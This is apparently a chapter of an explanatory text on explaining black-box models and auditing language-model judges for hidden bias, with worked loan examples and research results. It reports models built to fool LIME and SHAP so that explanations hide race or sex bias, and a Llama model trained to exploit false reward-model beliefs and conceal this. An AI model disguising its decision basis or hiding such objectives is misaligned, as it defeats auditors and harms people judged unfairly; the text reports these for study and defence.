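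## How can a black-box model be explained, and what does that show about its bias?

A foundation or a police force could break a feedback loop more easily if it knew what its model was responding to. It can't find out by reading the weights, because a modern model may have billions of them and no single weight corresponds to a reason. Researchers have developed methods for explaining a model from the outside and for building models that need no such explanation. Guidotti and colleagues grouped these methods under four problems.

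### Four problems

Suppose a bank buys a model that uses three facts about each loan applicant: postcode (north or south of the city), income (above or below £30,000) and credit record (at least a year, or less). The model approves only applicants from the north with a high income and a long record. Neither the bank nor its customers know this rule, so to them the model is a black box, b.

In the table, D is a dataset and f is whatever procedure the researchers use.

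| Problem | Formal statement | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the whole model | f(b, D) = c_g | A readable model that imitates b for every applicant | Trepan, which describes a neural network with a decision tree |
| Explain one outcome | f(b, D) = c_l | A readable model that imitates b around one applicant | LIME |
| Inspect the black box | f(b, D) = v | A picture of how outputs change with inputs | Partial dependence plots |
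| Design a transparent box | L(D) = c | A readable model that makes the decisions itself | Falling rule lists |

In the formal definitions, another function, ε, extracts the explanation from the readable model. For a whole model, it gives a set of explanations, ε(c_g) = E, such as the rules along the branches of a tree, and for one applicant x, a single explanation, ε(b, c_l, x) = e.

The readable models c_g and c_l are surrogates because they imitate the black box without replacing it. Guidotti and colleagues measure a surrogate's accuracy by how often it matches the true labels, and its fidelity by how often it matches the black box. If the bank's model refuses people who would have repaid, a surrogate with perfect fidelity will refuse them too.

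### Explaining one refusal

One applicant has a high income and a long credit history but lives in the south, and the model rejects her. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for explaining a single decision like this. LIME makes altered copies of her record, runs each one through the black box, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

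Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(b, g, π) + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, usually a limit on how many features g may use. L measures how badly g imitates the black box near the applicant:

L = sum over all copies z of π(z) × (b(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the applicant and the copy, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. LIME normally draws thousands of random copies, but with three features her record has only eight possible versions. If we choose σ so that each changed feature halves the weight, we get this table, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

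| What changes | Weight | Black box's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode | 1/2 | 1 |
| Income | 1/2 | 0 |
| Credit record | 1/2 | 0 |
| Postcode and income | 1/4 | 0 |
| Postcode and credit record | 1/4 | 0 |
| Income and credit record | 1/4 | 0 |
| All three | 1/8 | 0 |

For a table as regular as this one, the slope for each feature is the difference between two weighted averages. The model refuses all four versions with her own postcode, so their average is 0. The four with a northern postcode have a total weight of 1.125, and the approved one has a weight of 0.5, so their average is 0.44. Her own postcode therefore gets a slope of −0.44. By the same method, her income and credit record each get +0.22. The fitted model is

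g = 0.15 − 0.44 × postcode + 0.22 × income + 0.22 × credit record

where each feature is 1 if it keeps her own value and 0 if it changes. If we count a result above 0.5 as an approval, g matches the black box on all eight versions. Her income and record helped her, and her postcode decided the matter. If Ω allowed only one feature, LIME would report the postcode alone.

LIME explains a model's decision about a text by removing random words from copies of the text and checking how the model's output changes. The foundation could use it to see whether the word "Stanford" raises the water-filter proposal's score. This might be expensive with a large language model, since Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction by a much smaller model.

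### Describing the whole model with a tree

The bank might prefer one description that covers all its applicants. Trepan, a 1996 method, builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. It can create as many extra records as it needs, so even the lowest branches are based on plenty of data.

Suppose the bank fits a tree limited to two questions to the model's decisions on 1,000 past applicants. The best such tree uses postcode and income, and approves northerners with a high income.

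| Postcode | Income | Credit record | Applicants | Black box | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | High | Long | 400 | Approve | Approve |
| North | High | Short | 40 | Refuse | Approve |
| North | Low | Long | 150 | Refuse | Refuse |
| South | High | Long | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
| South | Low | Long | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
| South | Either | Short | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |

The tree makes the same decision as the black box for about 960 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 96 per cent. For comparison, a surrogate that refused everybody would score 60 per cent. All 40 disagreements are among the 50 applicants with a short credit record, so the tree's fidelity for that group is only 20 per cent. If most of them are recent immigrants, an auditor who reads the tree will miss the rule that excludes them. Auditors can guard against this by calculating fidelity separately for each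 group.

An auditor could find the missing rule by using LIME on one of the 40 cases, where the same arithmetic as before would give a short credit record a slope of −0.44. But the auditor would first have to pick one of those cases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that chooses a small, varied set of cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible.

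### Features that act through other features

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one feature, without using a surrogate. The auditor sets that feature to the same value in every record, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. The model approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants when the auditor gives them all a northern postcode, and none when the auditor gives them all a southern one.

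This still doesn't show whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. Suppose the auditor knows people's ethnicity from a survey, but it isn't one of the model's inputs. Changing it can't affect the decisions, even if nearly everyone in the south belongs to one minority.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, offer a way round this. They alter the other features just enough that nobody can use them to predict the feature in question, then run the black box on the altered data without retraining it. The drop in accuracy is the feature's indirect influence:

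influence of feature i = accuracy on the original data − accuracy with i obscured

They call a feature obscured if every possible method of guessing it from the remaining data has an error rate above a threshold, ε. They average the error rate over the groups so that a method can't score well just by always guessing the largest one.

Suppose three people in one group earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and three in another earn £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000. The procedure changes the incomes in both groups to £25,000, £35,000 and £45,000. Income can no longer be used to tell the groups apart, but each group's earners stay in the same order, so the model keeps some of the useful information.

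To test the audit, the team invented 6,000 records with a feature A, a feature B that was always twice A, and a feature C that was always minus A. They trained a decision tree that used only A. An earlier method, which measures direct influence, correctly found that B and C had no effect on the tree. In the new audit, obscuring A cut the tree's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, and obscuring B or C cut it to 53 per cent. Someone repairing the tree can ignore B and C, but if A were a postcode and B were ethnicity, an auditor would need to know that ethnicity was indirectly influencing the tree's decisions.

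The team used American census data to audit a decision tree that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Obscuring race changed about 8 per cent of its predictions, compared with 35 per cent for education. The audit doesn't show who gained or lost from those changes. It also alters one feature at a time, so it may miss groups that can be identified only by a combination of features, such as postcode and occupation. Guidotti and colleagues point out that all of these methods assume outsiders know every feature the black box uses, but a bank could link an application to other data about the person without telling anyone.

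### Snow, message headers and tanks

The wolf and husky classifier is the standard example of an explanation exposing a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, the classifier labeled an animal "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Guidotti and colleagues wrongly present the shortcut as an accident.

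They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced the prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look may explain some of the change, though probably not most of it.

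The same paper reports a shortcut that nobody had planned. A classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism got 94 per cent of the test posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3 per cent of web pages from elsewhere. A version trained without many of these misleading words got 69.0 per cent of the web pages right but only 88.6 per cent of the test posts, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

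The survey by Guidotti and colleagues also repeats an older story, in which the military trained a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It worked on the test photographs but failed in the field, because the enemy pictures came from overcast days and the friendly ones from sunny days. An online essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collects many versions of this story and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether they were real or plywood, and whether the classifier relied on clouds, shadows or differences in film development.

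The essay traces the story to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. A real tank-recognition project from those years used image processing that removed overall brightness, so it may not have had this flaw. Some army could still have made the mistake, but the story has no confirmed source and shouldn't count as evidence.

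### Do explanations match the model, or each other?

Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the survey, later tested popular explanation methods in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). They trained three kinds of model on each of two datasets, American census records and German credit applications. LIME's surrogates had a fidelity between 96 and 99.9 per cent.

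The team also measured "faithfulness" on 50 records per model. They removed the features marked as important in an explanation, one after another, and checked whether the model's performance changed in line with the importance scores. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1. LIME's average ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, and SHAP, the main alternative, never exceeded 0.44.

A surrogate can have high fidelity without explaining the model's decisions. In the loan example, a surrogate that always refuses matches the model's decision on seven of the eight versions of the applicant's record, but it gives no reason for the refusals. The faithfulness test also has a weakness, because removing a feature can produce records unlike any the model learned from. LIME did better in a test where the right answer was known. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain simple models that judged book and DVD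 reviews by at most ten words, and it found more than 90 per cent of the words the models used.

Bodria and colleagues also checked whether similar people got similar explanations, and none of the four methods they compared was notably stable. In another of their examples, two methods in one software package gave different explanations for a model's prediction that a person earned more than $50,000. The person's sex counted in favour of the prediction in one explanation and against it in the other. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which method they chose.

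Explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they compare a person with different things. SHAP compares the applicant's outcome with the average, which for the bank is an approval rate of 40 per cent, and divides the difference among her features. It fixes her values one at a time in every possible order, fills in the rest from other applicants' records, and averages the changes in the model's output. The refused southerner gets −0.50 for postcode, +0.08 for income and +0.02 for credit record, which add up to −0.40. LIME, which compares her with altered copies of herself, gave income and credit record equal weight. Both methods attribute the refusal to her postcode, but only SHAP gives income more weight than credit record.

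### Explanations that hide a bias

A company might also want its model to look fair when it isn't. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial records, which it may treat differently from the records of real people. In 2019, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built models that decided purely by race or sex, then disguised them so that the explanations pointed to a harmless feature. One of their three datasets was the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute.

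| Dataset | Deciding feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions as the openly biased model (LIME / SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% / 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 100% / 75% |
| German credit | Sex | 91% | 85% | 100% / 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and zero afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool. When the disguise used two harmless features instead of one, its success rate fell to 67 per cent on the COMPAS records and 71 per cent on Communities and Crime. The models built to fool SHAP also had to be less biased, as the last column shows. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of their decisions differed from those of the openly biased model.

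These results are for the standard versions of both tools at the time, and researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). The models' actual decisions would have revealed their bias without any explanation, because race or sex alone decided the outcome. An auditor should therefore ask for the decisions on real applicants as well as the explanations.

### Readable models and acceptable reasons

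Building a readable model from the start avoids the question of fidelity, because there is no black box to imitate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this whenever the stakes are high. A falling rule list, which Rudin developed with a colleague, is a series of if-then rules ordered from highest risk to lowest. A bank's list might read: if the applicant missed a payment last year, the chance of default is 30 per cent; otherwise, if the credit record is under a year, 12 per cent; otherwise, 4 per cent. Anyone can see that the second rule will affect recent immigrants.

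People can still miss bias in a model they can read, as the committee that reviewed the St George's program did. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because features that seem harmless can stand in for protected ones. Readable models are also much harder to build for images and text than for tables. The foundation can't replace its language model with three rules. The model will give reasons for a score if asked, but those reasons may not be what produced the score.

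A correct explanation of a model's decision can't settle whether the reason for it is acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that the model based its decision on the southerner's application on her postcode. The bank may argue that house prices are falling in the south, so loans there are riskier. A critic may reply that most of the city's minority families live in the south, and that the bank should assess her own house instead. LIME can't resolve this dispute because it only helps explain what the model did, and they disagree about what a lender should be allowed to use.

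### What EU law requires

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues warned that the new right to an explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would remain a "dead letter" without technology that could explain black boxes. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, but lawyers disagreed for years about what that phrase meant.

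On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on how automated credit assessments must be explained. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could do this by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Giving the customer the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

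A company can't refuse access to information simply by claiming it's a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't contain a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court read this right broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer somebody a contract. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule by buying its scores from someone else. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes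 a separate right to an explanation of some decisions based on "high-risk" systems.

The right to an explanation now has practical force, though it can be slow to use. The Austrian customer already had a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and the case reached Luxembourg only because the court responsible for enforcing that ruling didn't know what the company had to provide. The 2025 judgment also makes surrogates risky as legal explanations, since they may not describe what the model actually did. For example, if our bank sent its two-question tree to everyone it refused, 40 northerners with short credit records would read that they qualified for a loan.

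The judgment is more useful to the refused southerner, who could learn that she would have got the loan with a northern postcode. But the model also refused 199 other southerners with the same income and credit record, and she won't learn about them by using her right of access to her own data.

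## How is hidden bias in language models found and reduced?

Suppose the foundation asks its model why the water-filter proposal from Malawi scored 68. The model might answer that the maintenance plan was vague. Asked why the Stanford version scored higher, it might cite the clear budget, even though the maintenance plan is the same. Both comments could be fair, but neither mentions the university. A model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by predicting plausible words, and no step in that process checks what changed the score.

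### When the explanation follows the label

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested how much irrelevant labels affect the verdicts and explanations of language models acting as judges. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two summaries of a document with the same content in different words, so neither deserved to win. Five small open models compared the summaries with and without labels that credited one to a language model and the other to older summarising software.

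In one test, the judges gave a verdict, then judged the same summaries again with the labels swapped. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts. Labels could also affect an explanation when the verdict stayed the same. About 43 per cent of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that fitted the label, compared with 10 per cent or less for three of the other models. The study also reports that explanations changed almost completely, by about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is hard to trust because, by the study's own formula, it means a cosine similarity of −0.56 between the old and new explanations, which would be very unusual for two texts on the same subject.

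The team then had the judges write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, and score the summaries from those notes alone. This cut reversals to between 5 and 22 per cent. Just telling the judges to consider the same four criteria left the rate at 76 to 82 per cent.

Some of the improvement probably comes from judges declaring more ties. Without labels, judges that wrote notes first called 82 to 94 per cent of the pairs equal, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but real proposals usually differ, so the foundation might benefit less. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

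A final score can also hide a bias. Howell and colleagues describe an audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, in which some biases that looked weak in the final ratings reappeared in the probabilities the models gave each possible rating. Suppose a model gives the Stanford proposal a 10 per cent chance of a 6, 60 per cent of a 7 and 30 per cent of an 8. For the Malawian version, the chances are 30, 60 and 10 per cent. If the model always outputs its most probable rating, both proposals get a 7, but the averages are 7.2 and 6.8. An auditor can read these probabilities if the provider reveals them, or estimate them by running the model many times with random sampling.

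A bias in a model's probabilities may never affect its decisions. Qwen's preference for China, for example, mostly disappeared from its choices when it wrote an explanation first. But such a bias is still worth knowing about, because it could affect a decision when the prompt is different or the options are closely matched.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A paired test can only find a bias that somebody thought to test. BiasScope, the system from Lai and colleagues that reported a "novelty bias", automates the search for others. It begins with seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and works in rounds:

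1. A large "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to give it one of the known traits, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The judge chooses an answer and explains its choice. If it chose wrongly, the system asks it to explain further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, suggests new biases that might account for the mistakes, and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each suggested trait to the wrong answers in a separate test set. If the judge then makes more mistakes than before, the bias joins the list for the next round.

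This is a sensible way to use unreliable explanations. The judge's explanation of its mistake suggests a hypothesis, and the last step tests that hypothesis without assuming the explanation is true.

The system found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open judges. Adding the traits to answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics. Length may explain much of this increase. On another dataset, the traits raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 per cent, but it fell to 27.9 per cent when the team cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. Mistral 7B's error rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 per cent, then fell to 36.1 per cent after the cuts. Lai and colleagues emphasise that some effect remained. The cuts may also have removed passages that carried the other traits, so the test doesn't isolate the effect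 of length.

The team also used ten biases found in a very small model to build a harder test of 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7 per cent of the time, and the best of the five models tested, ByteDance's Doubao, did so 20.4 per cent of the time. The team kept only pairs that another model had already misjudged in both orders, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But they show that weaknesses found in a small model can also affect much larger ones.

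### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers can also compare a model with its earlier version. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two versions' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). They run both versions on ordinary web text and, at each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then find the tokens that appear most often on these lists, typically across 30 positions in each of 1,000 passages.

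Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of "chocolate" after "The committee met on" from one in ten million to one in a million. Nobody would notice the change in the model's answers, but the logit for "chocolate" has risen by about 2.3. If that logit also rises in passages about football and tax, the fine-tuning probably involved chocolate.

The team tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, and then to hide this. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The most frequently boosted tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and they related to at least a third of the 52 claims. When the team ran the comparison on Spanish text, colours also appeared among the boosted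 tokens, which matched a claim about colour words in Spanish answers. In an earlier contest to find the same 52 biases, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without the list would learn that chocolate was worth investigating, but not whether the model favoured or avoided it. The method also can't find a leaning that the earlier version already had. The foundation couldn't use it on most commercial models, because the method needs the logits of both versions.

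### Retraining a judge

Once developers find a bias, they can change what the model learns from. In the hospital software, a better label removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients. Models that judge text are often biased because a trait such as length or confidence accompanied good answers in their training data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, added examples that break this association. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers with attractive features, such as citations or neat formatting, and the judges learned to prefer the correct answers.

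The team tested 12 biases by measuring the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong when a misleading cue was added. For Qwen 2.5 7B, training with the special examples cut this share from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent, while the same training without them cut it only to 20.7 per cent. In two reward models, the special examples and a new training formula together cut the share from 33.3 to 12.2 per cent and from 31.2 to 9.3 per cent, but accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points.

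The retrained Qwen judge was right on 77.4 per cent of the pairs with misleading cues but only 72.1 per cent of the unaltered pairs. An unbiased judge should do equally well on both. In the added training examples, as in most of the test, the attractive feature belonged to the wrong answer, so the judge may have learned to treat it as a sign of error. If so, it could mark down a sound proposal for citing its sources. Developers could guard against this by giving the feature to right and wrong answers equally often in the training examples.

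Researchers have also tried to edit a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. Zhou and colleagues mention methods that separate length from quality inside a reward model, or that discourage it from representing irrelevant features, but they did not test them. Removing the pattern for a university's name could still leave patterns for its country or its style of English, just as the college's files still contained surnames after the group was deleted.

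### Hiding cues and changing the prompt

The foundation can't retrain a commercial model, but it can delete the line about the university so that the model can't react to it. Deleting the line may also change the scores overall. In the peer-review experiment by Howell and colleagues, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a paper had a named author. That puts the rejection rate for anonymous papers at about 8.4 per cent, higher even than the rate for papers from the less prestigious universities. The anonymous figure comes from only 500 runs on ten papers, but it suggests that the foundation should hide the names on every proposal or on none, because otherwise an applicant who forgets to remove a name could gain an advantage.

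Blinding is also imperfect, since GPT-4o-mini could recognise some authors without being told who they were. It also leaves formatting in place, which can affect a model's judgement. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and GPT-4o by 10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five models did so 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Soumik recommends putting all texts into one format before judging them, but did not measure how much this helps.

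Telling a model to be fair is easy but unreliable. Howell and colleagues cite research that found fairness instructions often reduced bias only superficially and failed in realistic settings. This fits the earlier result for Qwen, whose preference for China shrank by about half or less when researchers told it to be neutral.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better in Soumik's tests. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels on two sets of questions. The first set contains ordinary questions on which people sometimes declared a tie. In the second, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing.

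| Judge | Ordinary: plain prompt | Ordinary: order swap | Ordinary: step by step | Tricky: plain prompt | Tricky: order swap | Tricky: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
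| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

When Claude reasoned first, it gained 7.2 points on the ordinary questions and 13 on the tricky ones. Most of the other gains were small enough to be chance. Reasoning also reduced Claude's preference for formatting from 0.68 to 0.49. But Tapwal and colleagues found that their much smaller judges became easier to sway with padding or a confident tone when they reasoned through a list of criteria. The foundation would have to test this remedy on its own model.

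### Why swapping the order can lower accuracy

Soumik tested the order swap by running each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and recording a tie if the verdict changed. Suppose the foundation's model compares 100 pairs of proposals this way, and every pair has a better proposal. The model picks the better one both times in 75 pairs, the worse one both times in 15, and changes its verdict in ten. With a single random order, it would be right about 80 times. With the tie rule, it is right only 75 times, because the ten pairs recorded as ties are all errors. The rule helped on the ordinary questions because people had called some of those pairs ties. The foundation could avoid these errors by sending the ten pairs to a person.

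More capable judges change their verdicts less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges from two model families. Reversing the order changed 32.0 per cent of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, but only 11.7 to 14.7 per cent for the four MiniMax models. The newest of these, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts correlated at −0.96.

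Soumik, however, found almost no position bias. When both answers were identical, no judge favoured either position by more than 4 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because a judge's verdict on a given pair can depend on the order of the answers even if the judge favours each position equally often overall. Identical answers are also easy to call a tie, so this test may miss position bias that appears when the answers differ.

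### Why panels of judges help so little

A panel of judges can be more accurate than a single judge because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

Yang and colleagues model cases between these extremes by giving each question its own chance, q, that a judge answers it correctly. An easy question might have a q of 0.99 and a misleading one 0.05. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution with two parameters,

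α = p × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

where p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ (rho) is the correlation between votes being right on the same question. With p at 0.7 and ρ at 0.7, a majority of five is right about 71 per cent of the time. The four extra judges have added one percentage point instead of 14.

The real correlations were at least that high in most cases. When the team asked the same judge several times, the correlation (ρ) was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Predictions of a panel's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation cut these errors to less than one point.

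The paper's main example is less persuasive. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Because this judge was usually wrong, three votes with independent mistakes would have lowered its accuracy to about 44 per cent. The small gain therefore doesn't show that correlated mistakes limited the benefit of voting.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. The models may have learned from much of the same text, and model judges from rival companies often share a bias toward machine-written prose. Averaging their scores won't remove a shared bias.

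Letting judges debate appeared to help far more. When Qwen3 1.7B debated with much stronger models, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for answer A and didn't save the original replies, so some of the improvement could come from answers that became readable later.

### Can a correction go too far?

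A developer who trains a model not to disadvantage women might produce one that disadvantages men. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) report several results of this kind. They gave GPT models short, childlike sentences, half with feminine stereotypes and half with masculine ones, and asked who might have written them. The models attributed masculine sentences to girls much more often than feminine sentences to boys. They always assigned a female author to one sentence about playing football with a cousin called Michael.

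In another experiment, GPT-4 rated whether it was acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Maier's *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (2026), a summary of the study, the average was 3.34 for a male victim, while GPT-4 answered 1, "strongly disagree", every time for a female victim. For abuse, the averages were 4.20 for a man and 1 for a woman, but for torture, a more serious act, there was no clear difference. The bias also disappeared when GPT-4 ranked the violations directly.

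Maier attributes the difference to training for inclusiveness, and GPT-3.5's explanations for choosing a female author sometimes included "diversity". But a model's explanations of its own choices are weak evidence. The study also can't show whether post-training created the difference, because all the models in it had been through post-training. Testing a base model and its post-trained version on the same sentences would be more informative.

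More recent models show a related pattern when they assign blame. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour. In one, the user secretly spends money that a couple had set aside to feed their bees. Each scenario has one version told by a man and one by a woman. In conflicts between partners, ten models put the full blame on the user 23 percentage points more often, on average, when the user was a man. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao. In public conflicts, the average gap was only 6 points. Gemini 3 Pro classified the answers, so its biases could have affected these figures.

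In the scenarios about couples, changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. The models could therefore be harsher on men who behave badly, more protective of women who are treated badly, or both.

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested how gender affects the blame that models assign. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and made four versions of each, one for every combination of the poster's and the other person's gender. Four models judged the posts. Making the poster a woman reduced the odds that the poster was blamed by 9 to 52 per cent, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

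In one post, the writer refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models found a male writer blameless when the partner was his boyfriend, but three of them blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

Greater protectiveness towards women could therefore explain much of the gap in GAMA-Bench's scenarios about couples. It can't explain the gap in public conflicts, where the other person's gender was never given, or the more lenient treatment of female posters. The poster's gender and the other person's gender both seem to matter, with the other person's mattering more.

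The odds overstate the bias in practice. Changing one person's gender altered between 5.2 and 19.1 per cent of verdicts, and 64 to 73 per cent of those changes favoured women. After subtracting the changes that favoured men, the net effect was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Most posts were clear-cut, and if the chance of blame is 0.1 per cent, a ninefold increase in odds raises it to only 0.9 per cent. Other tests have found smaller differences too. Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026) cites one in which men received 0.16 points more blame on a scale from 0 to 7.

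Psychologists have documented since the 1990s that people tend to rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities. The models may have inherited this pattern from human writing and ratings, so the results don't prove that developers overcorrected. A test that checks only for harm to women would miss the pattern, whatever its origin. An auditor should measure differences in both directions and aim to eliminate them.

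### How to audit a judge of research proposals

The foundation can check its own model without access to its internals. It should first decide how large a gap in scores it will tolerate, for example by working out how large a gap would have changed last year's funding decisions.

1. **Make paired versions.** Staff take 40 past proposals and prepare a Stanford version, a Malawi version and one with no university. The model scores each version 20 times in separate conversations, using the prompt and settings it will use in real decisions. Suppose the Stanford versions average 2.1 points more than the Malawian ones, and this gap has a standard deviation of 4 points across proposals. The standard error is 4/√40, or 0.63, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.3 points. Staff should count 40 proposals here, not 800 runs, because repeated scores for one proposal say little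 about others.

2. **Compare with the blind baseline.** If the averages are 72.4 for Stanford, 72.1 with no university and 70.3 for Malawi, the model is mainly marking Malawi down. Staff can repeat the test with other universities, the applicant's gender, plain and formatted text, and human and machine-written summaries of the same plan.

3. **Swap the order.** If the model also chooses between proposals, it should see each pair both ways round. Staff record how often its verdict changes and pass those pairs to a person.

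4. **Check that the model can judge quality.** A model that gives every proposal 70 would pass all the tests so far. Staff therefore add a serious fault to some proposals, such as a filter that would need more water pressure than the village has, and see whether the scores fall. At least two specialists also score the anonymous versions independently. The model's agreement with them means little without knowing how well they agree with each other. Other specialists could score the named versions, each seeing only one version of a proposal, to show whether people have the same bias.

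5. **Keep the records.** Yang and colleagues recommend saving the original replies and reporting how many the program couldn't read and how it handled ties. The foundation should also save the prompt and the exact model version.

6. **Test again after every change.** A new model or a reworded prompt can alter the results, and a newer model isn't always a better judge. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next. The foundation should rerun the original 40 proposals to see what has changed, and add some new ones in case the old ones have found their way into the model's training data.
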